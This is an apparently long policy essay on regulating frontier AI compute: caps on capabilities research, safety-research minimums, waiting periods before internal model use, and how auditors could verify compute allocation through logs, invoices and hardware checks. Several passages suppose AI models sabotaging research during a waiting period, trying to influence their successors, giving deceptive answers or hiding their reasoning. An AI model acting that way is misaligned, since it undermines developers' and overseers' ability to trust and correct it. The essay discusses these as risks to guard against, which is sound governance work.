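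In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also prioritizes risk over resources. His outline for a law includes risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he prefers capability thresholds to compute caps and would let regulators block a model that passed a threshold if its safety had not improved to match. He gives no values for the thresholds.

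Under a risk limit, the division of compute and staff matters only as evidence of whether a company meets the limit. A company with 2% of its compute in safety research could pass because it uses a slower but safer training method, and one with 25% could fail. The AI Futures Project likes this flexibility because a company that caught a model trying to influence its successor would have a reason to withdraw it at once. No required share of compute would give the company that reason. The group also points out that a company that has to keep this month's risk low may have little reason to fund research that will take several years to produce useful results.

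### Are inputs the right thing to judge?

Compute and staff are inputs, while outsiders who worry about AI mostly care whether the models are safe. Devoting a larger share of compute to safety research may do little to make them safer. A developer that has good safety experiments for 10% of its compute but must devote 25% will fill the remainder with weaker ones. The AI Futures Project concedes that compulsory publication could make the research worse, because a company might keep its best code and newest methods out of experiments it has to publish.

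Some valuable safety work needs little compute. Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, according to Diario TI, work that probably took more engineering time than GPU time. Giving a named person the authority to shut down a misbehaving model takes no compute. And if a developer accepts a slower training method because it leaves the model's reasoning readable, the extra GPU-hours will probably appear in the records as capabilities research, so the more careful company looks worse.

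A newer problem with headcounts is that AI systems can now do some of the research. IFP describes an experiment on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time, five to seven days. One experiment does not show that models can replace a safety team. But if results like this become common, twenty researchers with enough compute for thousands of agents may get more done than two hundred without it. The agents would appear in the company's records as internal inference, so an auditor who counted only people would miss them.

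The main argument for judging inputs is that an auditor can count them, whereas a risk estimate depends on judgement. The AI Futures Project argues this, although it prefers a risk limit in principle. A compute rule applies equally to every frontier company, and if an official took a bribe to ignore a breach, the records would still show it. If an assessor puts a company's risk at 0.8% instead of 1.2%, nobody can prove that she was biased. Companies would press assessors for the lower figure, and a hostile government could press for the higher one. Assessors would also start with little practice, since METR's existing risk report on frontier developers contains no numerical estimate of risk. thezvi similarly doubts that anyone could specify a written risk report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game.

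This reply is stronger for some inputs than for others. External inference serves customers, so an auditor can check more than the research team's own description. Safety research has no such outside check, and Larsen and Dean admit that they cannot crisply define capabilities work either. Counting resources also gives better evidence of neglect than of adequacy. A developer that promises to solve alignment but uses only 0.5% of its compute for safety research should explain why, but a 25% share would not show that the research is any good. The August proposal addresses part of this problem by having the government measure the models' capabilities and adjust the compute shares if progress is too fast. That would correct a cap that fails to slow development, but it would not reveal whether the minimum share reserved for safety was going to useless research.

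### Caps compared with waiting periods

Another type of rule limits which models a developer may use for its research, rather than how it divides its compute. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Amodei proposes waiting 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, and a qualified agency could extend that wait. Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait for its own models, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

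A cap slows research immediately because the company loses chips the day the cap takes effect. A waiting period does little while each new model is only slightly better than the last. It does much more when models improve quickly, which is when the AI Futures Project thinks a slowdown is most valuable. The project also sees a safety benefit that a cap lacks, because a new model that would sabotage AI research could not do so until the waiting period ended. Outsiders would probably have access to the model before its developer could use it for research.

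elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge caps to be about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would combine the two if politics allowed. They were responding to Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who prefers to block the internal use of new models. The post describes itself as rough and says that its conclusion could easily change. If one rule turned out to be much easier to pass, they would support that one.

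With a waiting period, an auditor doesn't have to add up a whole fleet's GPU-hours, but she still has to find out which model helped with which job and whether the job was AI research. The rule also does not measure how the company divides its resources, since a developer could wait nine months before using each new model and still give its safety team no compute. Amodei's version exempts safety work from the wait, which gives researchers who want the newest model a reason to describe their project as safety. The AI Futures Project would drop such exemptions if they made the rule too easy to game, but then safety researchers would have to work with old models too.

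## How can an auditor check where the compute goes?

A cap on capabilities research, a minimum for safety research and a waiting period for new models each require someone to know what a developer's chips are doing. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that nearly every plan to slow AI development depends on this knowledge, because a company could evade almost any restriction by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. He therefore proposes the verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD) as a first step, and reports "medium" confidence in his reasoning. A week later, Larsen and Dean described how to produce one. The developer would log its computing jobs, classify them and publish the totals, and an outside auditor would verify the result.

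### Logging every job

The developer would keep a database of all the compute it uses, measured in GPU-hours. Each entry would give the type of chip, the time window and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the entry would also list the code and datasets, any other jobs it started, and any AI agent that launched it. For inference, the entry would give the model, the number of tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) and whether the output feeds into training. Entries for monitoring jobs would identify the jobs they monitor.

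The links between jobs matter because AI agents now start much of the work. Suppose a researcher asks a coding agent to improve a training method, and the agent launches 200 experiments overnight. The links let an auditor assign all of the compute to the same project. Without them, she would see a conversation that used little compute and 200 unexplained jobs.

In one of Larsen and Dean's sample entries, a user named mchen runs a script called train.py for 96,000 GPU-hours, which is plainly a training run. In another, a user named rlopez runs evals.py on a set of reinforcement learning environments. The script's name suggests that rlopez is testing a model, but developers also train models in such environments, so an auditor would have to read the code to tell which this is.

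Some customers have zero-data-retention agreements, under which the developer does not keep their prompts or the model's answers. For these customers, the log would show the auditor how many tokens they bought, but not what they did with them.

An auditor could avoid most of the work of logging everything by checking only the big training runs. Lifland objects that researchers would keep finding better algorithms while the big runs waited for approval. These unused improvements, which he calls a "software overhang", could cause a sudden jump in capabilities once somebody approved the next run, and a rival could steal them in the meantime. Epoch AI's accounts of OpenAI's 2024 spending support his concern about how much this check would miss, since the final training runs of released models used only about a tenth of the company's R&D compute.

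### Turning the log into shares

The developer next converts its GPU-hours to a common unit. If mchen's job ran on GB200s, its 96,000 GPU-hours count as about 243,000 H100-hours at Epoch AI's ratio of 2.53 H100s per GB200.

Converting GPU-hours to H100-equivalents can change the shares a good deal. If a developer gives its safety team 10,000 hours on old H100s and its capabilities team 10,000 hours on GB200s, safety gets half of the raw GPU-hours but 28% of the H100-equivalent hours (10,000 of 35,300). The right ratio may also depend on the job, since a newer chip can have a bigger advantage in inference than in training. Larsen and Dean would have the company publish the ratios it used, which would let anyone who disagreed redo the calculation.

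Human reviewers and AI classifiers would then sort the jobs. The AI classifiers are presumably needed because no group of people could read the whole log. As under the proposed cap, a job would count as capabilities compute if it had any positive effect on capabilities. Larsen and Dean don't think the exact boundary matters much, as long as a company cannot use the remaining compute for work with large effects on capabilities.

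Last, the developer estimates its idle compute, which covers spare chips kept in case others fail, machines that are down, and new racks not yet in use. An auditor has good reason to check this estimate closely, because without it a company could leave a job out of the log and nobody would notice that the total was short.

Rules of this kind amount to an accounting standard, and AI has no settled one. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, by Casper, Bailey and Schreier, proposes seven principles for writing one, because ambiguities in how companies count compute create loopholes in laws that depend on the count. They say the standard should be hard to game, give consistent results across companies and jurisdictions, and not discourage companies from reducing risk. A standard that counted monitoring compute toward the project being monitored would fail the last requirement,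 because under a cap, a capabilities team that added monitors would use up more of its allowance and have a reason to switch them off. VCAD logs monitoring separately, which at least makes it possible to avoid this problem.

### A worked example

Larsen and Dean illustrate the result with an invented developer, but they give only percentages. The GPU-hours below assume that the developer has one million H100-equivalents, which supply 336 million GPU-hours in fourteen days (1,000,000 × 24 × 14).

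| Use of compute | Share | Million GPU-hours in 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 63.8 |
| Customer traffic fed back into training | 2% | 6.7 |
| Safeguard classifiers (monitors that check for misuse) | 4% | 13.4 |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 215.0 |
| Non-capabilities research | 4% | 13.4 |
| Idle | 7% | 23.5 |

Larsen and Dean count 66% of compute towards capabilities. Capabilities research takes 64%, and the other 2% served customers in conversations that the company then trained on, either directly or after paraphrasing them. Ordinary accounts would put this 2% under customer service, bringing that category to 21%. VCAD counts it towards capabilities because it helps to make the next model better. The difference is small here, but if the company trained on all of its customer traffic, the capabilities total would be 85%.

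The safety share depends even more on what one counts. Non-capabilities research is 4% of all compute. A company that also counted its safeguard classifiers could report 8%. Alternatively, it could leave out customer use and idle chips and report that 5.9% of its research compute (4 out of 68) went to non-capabilities research.

Anthropic has published a figure of this last kind, though developers usually don't disclose how much compute goes to safety. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* reports that about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety work. For research carried out by AI, the share was 12%. If research takes about the same share of Anthropic's compute as of the invented developer's, that 6% is about 4% of Anthropic's total compute.

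Anthropic called its figures conservative because compute that contributed equally to safety and capabilities counted as capabilities work. Under VCAD's stricter rule, a project that was mostly about safety but slightly improved the model would also count as capabilities, while Anthropic's rule seems to let the company count it as safety. The bigger weakness is that Anthropic chose the week and classified the compute itself. An auditor could repeat the calculation for other weeks to see whether July was typical.

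### Publishing the result

Larsen and Dean suggest a public report every two weeks. It would give the shares, the methods the company and the auditor used, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, with larger projects more likely to appear.

Thirty projects are enough to catch large-scale mislabelling if the descriptions are honest. If a tenth of the compute in this category were actually capabilities research, a sample of 30 projects would have a 0.9^30, or about 4%, chance of missing all of it. If only a fiftieth were mislabelled, a single report would miss it more than half the time, but a year of reports would cover 780 projects and almost certainly include some of it. The sample would not cover jobs that the company labelled as serving customers, which in the example use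 nearly five times as much compute.

The report can deter lying only if someone can punish a company for filing a false one. Larsen and Dean would first include it in the framework that California's SB 53 requires of developers, then move it to a channel with real liability, such as the company's financial disclosures. They expect this to prompt a good deal of internal checking, because a chief executive who may be liable for a number will want to know where it came from. They also note that, even with liability, executives might lie, staff might deceive their own leadership, and a company might game the measure without making a false statement.

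Lifland considers publication less important than verification. A regulator could enforce a cap using figures that only it and the auditor had seen. But rivals could not then see whether a company was keeping to its cap, and reassuring them is one of the main reasons for a company to do so before the law requires it.

### Was the visible compute used as claimed?

According to Lifland, an auditor has to check two things: that the compute she can see is split as the company claims, and that the company isn't using other compute she can't see.

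To check the compute she can see, an auditor can start with the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips. Its records should agree with the company's database. A cluster of 10,000 chips supplies 3.36 million GPU-hours in fourteen days. If the database shows 3 million hours of jobs and 200,000 idle, the auditor can ask what happened to the other 160,000. She doesn't need to know anything about AI research to ask this, and the explanation may be a harmless logging fault.

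An auditor can use power records to check compute use without relying on the scheduler. A chip training a model draws far more electricity than one waiting for work, so a hall that is recorded as idle but draws full power needs an explanation. To learn what a busy chip was working on, the auditor has to read the code for individual jobs, see which models and datasets they used, and ask the people who ran them what they were for. She should sample jobs by compute rather than by number, since one large training run can use more compute than thousands of small experiments together.

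Talking to staff helps an auditor decide which compute jobs to inspect. An engineer may mention that a project changed its name in March or that one team always borrows another's chips. The AI Futures Project suggests that interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough to verify a compute split if the government were willing to impose harsh penalties, but it would still prefer auditors to have the same access as privileged employees. That preference seems right, because a whistleblower can expose a large, deliberate deception but is unlikely to know whether the safety share was 4% or 6%.

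An auditor could use the same records to check whether a company had kept to a waiting period such as Anthropic's 14 days. The log gives the model and time window for every internal inference job, so the auditor could search it for the new model during its first 14 days. A fortnightly share of compute would not show whether the company had waited. Lifland points out that the auditor would also have to make sure the company had not used the model through an outside customer's account.

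Developers can share a lot of internal data when they want to. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR's review of the speed of Anthropic's development used data covering about 11 weeks, but Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could publish about its more detailed estimates.

### Is any compute hidden?

Even a perfect audit of the log is of little use if a tenth of the company's chips are missing from it. Lifland therefore thinks nearly all proposals need a verified inventory of compute as well as a verified allocation. The inventory would have to cover every chip the company owns or rents, wherever it is.

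The best evidence for checking an inventory comes from other companies, whose records the developer cannot alter. Chip makers have records of what they sold, cloud providers of what they rented out, and electricity suppliers of how much power each site used. If purchases and cloud invoices show one million H100-equivalents but the log accounts for only 940,000, including idle chips, then 60,000 are missing. Those could have supplied 20.2 million GPU-hours in fourteen days, more than the invented developer used for all its non-capabilities research.

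A gap of that size would be hard to hide physically. At Epoch AI's figure of 1,450 watts per chip, 60,000 H100s need 87 megawatts. GB200s providing the same compute need about 50 megawatts. But if the missing chips sit among declared ones at a site that already draws several hundred megawatts, the auditor has to know the mix of chips there quite precisely to detect them from the power bill.

Outside estimates are much too imprecise to detect 60,000 missing chips, since Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI alone is more than 900,000 H100-equivalents wide. They could still expose a very large omission. If OpenAI had declared 800,000 H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, far below the bottom of that interval, an auditor would have had good reason to question the figure.

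Cloud providers may be an auditor's most useful source of evidence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that, for domestic regulation, trusted intermediaries such as cloud providers could verify how customers use AI chips. A developer might split or alter a large job to evade the rules. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, conclude that cloud providers could probably detect such splitting, given realistic assumptions about what they can observe. However, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI run much of their AI on their own group's chips, so the intermediary would belong to the company under audit.

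Compute that someone else uses on the developer's behalf is harder to find. An outside firm could do AI research with the developer's public models and pass back the results, or the developer could use a competitor's models for its own research. Neither arrangement involves undeclared chips, so the auditor would have to look for payments, contracts and data coming in from outside. Larsen and Dean recommend that each report explicitly state that the company does none of this. The statement would not prove anything, but a company that did so anyway would be lying rather than using a loophole, and could be liable.

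A government could make the inventory far more reliable by tracking chips from the factory. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends such a proposal from Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scheme for an agreement between the United States and China. Chip factories, buyers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips. The essay compares this to US regulation of medicines such as Xanax, which are still very cheap. With access to this register, an auditor could start with a list of the company's chips instead of assembling one from invoices without being sure she had seen them all.

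### How much error can an audit tolerate?

Larsen and Dean do not think their basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under a binding limit would have much more to gain by cheating. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even under significant pressure to cheat, though the usefulness of that limit depends on the quantity the percentage refers to.

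Suppose it means six percentage points of total compute. For the invented developer, that is 20.2 million GPU-hours, about 50% more than the 13.4 million it uses for non-capabilities research. An auditor who measured this research at 4% could say only that the true share was between zero and 10%. She could not enforce a safety floor of 5%, the level at which the AI Futures Project would start. With a floor of 25%, she could be sure that a company measured at 10% was in breach, but not that a company measured at 22% was.

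The same error would matter much less for a cap on capabilities research. If the auditor measures capabilities research at 66%, the true share is at least 60%, four times the 15% cap that Larsen and Dean propose. She would struggle to judge compliance only when the company is close to the cap, because a reading of 18% could mean a true share anywhere from 12% to 24%.

If the error is instead 6% of the quantity the auditor is measuring, a safety share of 4% would lie between about 3.8% and 4.2%, and she could enforce even a small floor. The two readings lead to opposite conclusions about whether VCAD could protect safety research, so anyone who wants to use it that way should first settle how the error is defined.

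A company has an incentive to understate its capabilities research if that research is capped, and to overstate its safety research if it has to meet a minimum. Relabelling a capabilities project as safety does both, whereas hiding a cluster of chips helps with the cap but hardly affects the minimum. An auditor who has found the hidden chips may therefore still have a poor estimate of the share of compute that goes to safety. Averaging many reports reduces random errors, but it doesn't correct the estimate if the company mislabels the same project every fortnight.

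No technical argument can decide how much uncertainty is acceptable. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and each number was a political, not technical, judgement about how much doubt a government would accept. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed intrusive inspection. A law on compute could similarly set a firm cap on capabilities research but include nothing enforceable on safety.

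### Can software or hardware replace the auditor?

An audit of logs and invoices relies largely on the company's own records. Several groups are developing ways to check what a chip did without trusting those records. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), which came out of a workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy, suggests that mechanisms built into the hardware could support verifiable reports of how much compute a job used without revealing other details. Such reports would help most with checking the inventory and the totals.

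Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) describes how two companies, Lucid Computing and Amodo Design, are trying to determine what kind of job a chip is running. Lucid's software runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the chip that its operator should not be able to tamper with. It can check whether a particular model is running, or whether the chip is being used for training, and give outsiders a yes or no. Amodo's method repeats parts of a job and compares the outputs. If a data centre claims to have run an approved model but the repeated calculation gives a different answer, something is wrong.

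Both methods could help verify the split between training and inference, but they can't find a hidden data centre and they need the cooperation of the company under inspection. Free Times cites researchers at RAND, an American research institute, who think a complete account would require at least six layers of verification, including network monitoring, interviews and whistleblower protection.

A third approach is to prove mathematically which model produced an answer. In November 2026, Anthropic and several partners released FlashProve, a prototype that does this for one reply at a time. The provider first publishes a mathematical fingerprint of the model. For each reply, it can generate a proof that anyone can check against the fingerprint without seeing the model's weights. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026)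 reports that checking one proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. In tests on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, the overhead of producing proofs was about 72 times per GPU, rising to 94 times under the heaviest load.

No developer has enough compute to prove every request this way. The invented developer uses 63.8 million GPU-hours a fortnight to serve customers. Proving all of that work would take 72 times as much, or roughly 4.6 billion GPU-hours, which is almost fourteen times all the compute it has. Proving a random one in a thousand requests is more realistic, and would take about 4.6 million GPU-hours, or 1.4% of its compute.

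FlashProve also has a compatibility problem. It works on a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, whereas developers normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies generated in the usual way matched the whole-number model's top-ranked token at every position. The public code is labelled an unmaintained research artifact, and Anthropic has announced no plans to use FlashProve in its commercial services.

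Even if FlashProve were compatible and added little overhead, it would give an auditor only part of the answer. It could show that a particular model wrote a particular reply, which would help an auditor check whether a new model was answering requests during its waiting period. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that such proofs could contribute to "verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements". But the same model could write replies for customers and replies to train the next model, and the proof would be equally valid for both.

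*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes another design, in which devices attached to the cables between machines capture evidence of what the chips are doing. The developer keeps this evidence because it contains trade secrets and customers' data. The auditor receives only signed hashes, short codes that would no longer match if someone changed the evidence. Later, the auditor picks some hashes at random, and the developer has to put the matching evidence into a secure environment that produces a disclosure in a format both sides have agreed on. The developer can't safely falsify any record because it doesn't know in advance which ones the auditor will pick.

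Automatic checks would answer one of the main objections to audits, that they expose too much. War on the Rocks argues that every gain in assurance may reveal something valuable, and a VCAD log would contain the names of unreleased models, the code of experiments and the contents of customers' conversations. But *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that such a system needs testing to find its typical false alarms, and that the two sides must agree in advance how to investigate an alarm until they can attribute it to a technical fault or to cheating.

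None of this technology is ready for an auditor to use across a whole company. David (in Somerville) (2026) says in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools "aren't ready to deploy today", and that a treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. He is not an expert and used AI heavily in his research, but the state of FlashProve fits his assessment.

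Such tools are also most needed between countries. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that an international agreement may have no intermediary that every party trusts. An auditor of an American company can instead ask its cloud provider for invoices, interview its staff and, if the law supports her, hold its executives to what they sign. For that kind of audit, having people read logs and invoices is the only method that could cover a whole developer now. Software might first be useful for spot-checking whether a job was training or inference, which would leave the auditor more time to find out what the research was for.

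### How developers have responded

VCAD is still a proposal, and no developer appears to have tried it. Larsen and Dean say they hope that they and others can turn it "into something workable". A two-week pilot on one cluster would be enough to show how many jobs the classifiers could not categorize and whether the auditor's breakdown of compute came close to the company's own.

In September 2026, two months before Lifland's article, Anthropic proposed three kinds of measurement that developers could publish to show how fast AI was advancing. One of them tracks how much compute goes to AI research and development, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Publishing that figure would give outsiders the research total in a VCAD, though an auditor would not necessarily have confirmed it.

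Amodei's outline for a federal law does not seem to require compute disclosure. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) lists five rules from the outline, and none of them requires it. If Lifland is right, the outline's waiting period still needs something like VCAD, because an evaluator can't confirm that a developer is holding back a new model unless she can account for the chips the model might be running on.

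thezvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI published a different measure, the perplexity of its base models over time, and proposed it as a way to understand progress and help pace development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It captures progress directly, including progress from better algorithms that use no extra chips. But it doesn't show how much compute safety researchers get, because it could fall at the same rate whether they had 4% of the compute or none.

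## How can safety research be told apart from capabilities research?

An auditor with a complete log of a developer's computing jobs would still have to decide which ones were safety research, and two people who agree on what each job did can disagree about that.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 50,000 examples that teach it to admit when it doesn't know an answer. A safety researcher might run this job to stop the model from misleading people, and a product team might run it because customers complain about wrong answers. The code, data, GPU-hours and resulting model would be identical. The AI Futures Project thinks a regulator would find it very hard to separate safety research from capabilities research, partly because the company knows much more about its research than the regulator does, and partly because most research will probably be a mixture of the two. Better logs reduce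 the company's information advantage, but the regulator would still have to decide how to classify mixed research.

### Hard cases

OpenAI's work on instruction-following is the best-known example of research that is both safety and capabilities work. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI had people write and rank answers, then used reinforcement learning to make its models produce the kind of answer people ranked highly. The aim was to align the models with what users intended. But people also preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI soon used a similar method to build ChatGPT, so this alignment research was also one of the most commercially valuable advances of its time.

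Interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, can help capabilities research without anyone planning it. A safety team might spend 1 million GPU-hours on a tool that traces why a model gives deceptive answers. If pretraining engineers then use the tool, perhaps without the safety team's knowledge, to find a fault in their data and avoid 3 million GPU-hours of failed training, the safety project has freed more compute for capabilities than it used.

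An evaluation built for safety research can later be used for capabilities research, because its tasks and scoring method can also be used in reinforcement learning. One team might build 500 tasks in March to test whether a model can break into computer networks, and another might use them in September to train a model for security work. The September training is capabilities research, and an auditor could find it by searching the log for the March dataset. It is less clear whether the auditor should reclassify the March compute. If every reuse led to a revision, all published shares would be provisional, so it may be better to keep the old figure and list the reuse in the next report. An evaluation can also speed up capabilities research when nobody trains on it, since it gives developers another score to improve. *&lt;standup_comedian&gt; What’s the deal with evals &lt;/standup_comedian&gt;*,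 an informal forum post, argues that this side effect is large.

Monitoring is hard to classify because it can bring in revenue. A bank may refuse to buy an AI agent until the developer can detect when the agent sends customer data to the wrong place. A monitor that does this reduces a real risk without making the model more capable, but it also wins the contract, and the developer can spend the revenue on more chips. If such indirect effects counted, almost everything a profitable company does would be capabilities research. A usable rule has to count only direct effects on models and on the methods for building them.

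IFP would broaden the safety category further, since it also wants companies to move resources into research that makes society more resilient to AI. This research can overlap with capabilities too. A developer that trains a model to find software flaws so that defenders can fix them also makes the model better at finding flaws to exploit. IFP leaves open which research activities a slowdown should cover.

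### Purpose, team or effect

The easiest way to tell safety research from capabilities research is to accept the purpose that researchers state. An auditor can make this a little more reliable by requiring them to state it before the project starts and then checking whether they measured anything related to safety. But the researchers work for the company that benefits from the safety label, and a coding agent can write a plausible safety rationale for any experiment in seconds.

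Classifying by team is easier to check, because the log records whose account started each job. OpenAI took roughly this approach in its 2023 compute pledge, which named the team that would receive the compute. But a company can quickly raise its safety share without changing anyone's work, for example by moving a training group of 40 people under the head of safety. Counting by team also misses safety work done elsewhere, which matters for companies such as Anthropic that say they spread this work across their teams.

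Classifying research by its effect on capabilities best fits the purpose of a cap, which is to slow progress whatever the researchers intended. It is also the hardest method to apply. Measuring the effect of a new technique would require training one model with it and another without it, which takes compute, and the benefit might only appear a year later in another team's work.

The choice can matter more than any error in the log. The invented projects below used 20 million GPU-hours between them.

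| Project and team | Million GPU-hours | By stated purpose | By team | By effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting deception (alignment) | 5 | Safety | Safety | Non-capabilities |
| Instruction training (alignment) | 6 | Safety | Safety | Capabilities |
| Interpretability tool also used for debugging (interpretability) | 3 | Safety | Safety | Capabilities |
| Tests for cheating, also used for training (reinforcement learning) | 2 | Safety | Other | Capabilities |
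| Monitor that customers require (product) | 4 | Safety | Other | Non-capabilities |

If the developer used 100 million GPU-hours for all its research that quarter, safety's share is 20% by purpose and 14% by team. By effect, 9% of research compute went to non-capabilities work, but not all of that is necessarily safety work. Redesigning an app's menus, for example, affects neither capabilities nor safety. An auditor enforcing a cap on capabilities research can ignore this difference, but an auditor enforcing a minimum for safety research also has to check whether each project reduces a risk.

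### The VCAD rule for mixed projects

Larsen and Dean's VCAD rule counts any job with a positive effect on capabilities as capabilities research, so all 6 million GPU-hours of instruction training in the table would go in that category. None of those hours would count as safety research, despite the training's safety benefit.

An all-or-nothing rule avoids a lot of argument. If an auditor had to divide each mixed project between safety and capabilities, the company could claim that instruction training was 80% safety, and she would have little basis for saying 50% instead. Under the VCAD rule, she only has to find one real benefit to capabilities.

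Larsen and Dean are inconsistent about where safety research ends and capabilities research begins. They define capabilities compute as compute with "any" positive effect on capabilities, but they define non-capabilities research as having "minimal" capabilities side effects. They also count internal inference as safety if it has no "significant" capabilities side effects. A safety project that improves a model's coding score by 0.1% is capabilities research under the first definition but could be safety research under the other two. An auditor would need a numerical threshold, or at least a set of examples that have already been classified. Larsen and Dean have reason to settle the definition, since misclassified capabilities compute is one of the two kinds of evasion that worry them most.

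Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set three requirements for a definition. First, restricting the compute it covers should substantially slow AI progress. Second, the restriction should still work when companies adjust or reframe their work to escape it. Third, reasonable experts should mostly agree on how the definition classifies a project, even if they disagree about how useful the project is for capabilities. They point out that counting everything an AI company does as capabilities would satisfy all three. They propose a narrower definition so that companies could use the rest of their compute for safety and for giving outsiders access to models, which spreads power and information about what the models can do.

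Westover and Sheffield would rather count a harmless project as capabilities than miss a harmful one. This seems right for a cap, but it could discourage some safety research. Under a cap of 15%, instruction training would compete for the same allowance as the next big pretraining run, and a company worried about its rivals may well choose the pretraining run. The company would also have a reason to prefer safety projects that have no use in building models, which could exclude some of the most practical ones. Westover and Sheffield suggest dropping the exemption for narrow safety work if it proves too hard to judge. Every safety experiment would then use up part of the capabilities allowance, and the cap could displace the research it was meant to give more time to.

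They also treat activities that use little compute as negligible. This works for calculating a company's percentages, because a small job hardly changes them whichever way the auditor classifies it. It works less well for judging progress. Reinforcement learning for OpenAI's largest instruction-following model took less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3, yet it changed what people could do with the model.

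The AI Futures Project describes an alternative that would accept mixed projects and measure how much they advance capabilities. Auditors would confirm that a company was using the compute for safety research, then estimate how much its frontier models would gain if it applied whatever the research had revealed about capabilities. The regulator would adjust the safety minimum based on that estimate. The group's forecast assumes that spending 25% of compute on safety advances capabilities as much as spending 5% on capabilities research would, so a safety GPU-hour contributes a fifth as much to capabilities as a capabilities GPU-hour. If auditors found that it contributed two-fifths as much, the same 25% would advance capabilities as much as 10% spent on capabilities research, and the regulator might lower the minimum. This is more informative than a yes-or-no label, but the auditors would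 have to estimate the value of ideas that nobody had yet tried at full scale.

### Publishing instead of classifying

The AI Futures Project prefers a publication rule, under which the auditor would only check that a company had published the code and results from its safety share. The auditor would then rarely need to classify research as safety or capabilities.

Requiring developers to publish the research they count as safety work gives them less reason to include capabilities research in it. Suppose a developer uses 4 million GPU-hours of its safety share to find a training method that cuts costs by 10%. If it has to publish the method, its rivals get the same saving for free, and it gains no advantage over them. It would do better to use its remaining capabilities allowance for such work, where it can keep the results secret, and use the safety share for real safety research. Publication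 also lets outside researchers spot projects that have nothing to do with safety.

The incentive is weaker when rivals can't use what a company publishes. A method that only works on the company's own chips, or on a cluster larger than anyone else has, would still give it an advantage after publication. The rule would also need a deadline, because a company that could wait a year before publishing could use the method to train its next model and release the details once they were out of date. Publishing a real advance also speeds up the whole industry, including developers abroad. The AI Futures Project thinks publishing all AI research is less desirable if the United States does it alone than under an international agreement, which is one reason its domestic proposal applies only to safety research.

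The main drawback of requiring safety researchers to publish everything, including intermediate outputs, is that they would lose access to the company's best methods. To find out whether the next model hides its reasoning, a researcher would ideally test that model with the company's production code. But publishing all of that work would show rivals how the company builds its models, so her managers may tell her to use an older or open model instead. She can publish that work safely, but her findings may not apply to the model people are worried about.

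To reduce this problem, the AI Futures Project would allow redactions. By default, companies would publish all results, and all code except categories approved in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers who needed to withhold more could appeal to the auditor case by case. The auditor would see the complete records and have instructions to make sure that any progress on capabilities was published.

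Redaction brings back some of the classification that publication was supposed to avoid. Before an auditor lets a company withhold 200 lines of code, she has to judge whether they contain a capabilities advance. But she only has to judge the withheld parts, and the company has to ask her first. If half the code in the safety share ends up redacted, the scheme will have become ordinary classification, so she should report how much she has let companies withhold.

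Some safety results also shouldn't be public at all. A test of whether a model can help design a virus may produce instructions a person could use, and a study of how to bypass a safeguard may describe methods that work against models already on sale. An auditor could approve redactions here too, but the reason would be public safety, and the redactions wouldn't help rivals tell whether the company had spent that part of its budget on capabilities research.

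The proposal also lets companies donate the compute to outside safety non-profits. An outside group has less reason to pick projects that help the donor's next model. However, it would face the same problem with production methods, since the donor is unlikely to share them.

### A blind test with two reviewers

When an auditor has to classify projects, she can at least measure how reliable the classification is. She would first use the links in the log to group jobs into projects, then draw projects at random in proportion to their compute, as Larsen and Dean suggest for the sample in their public reports. A project with 2% of research compute would have a 2% chance of selection at each draw. Unlike their sample, hers should include projects that the company calls capabilities, so that she can find safety work labelled as capabilities as well as the reverse.

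Two reviewers would each receive the code, datasets, results and a list of later jobs that used them, after the auditor had removed the company's label and the names of the team and project. Each reviewer would record a category and a reason without seeing the other's answer. A third person could settle disagreements, but the report should still give the original answers, because they show how much of the final figure depends on judgement.

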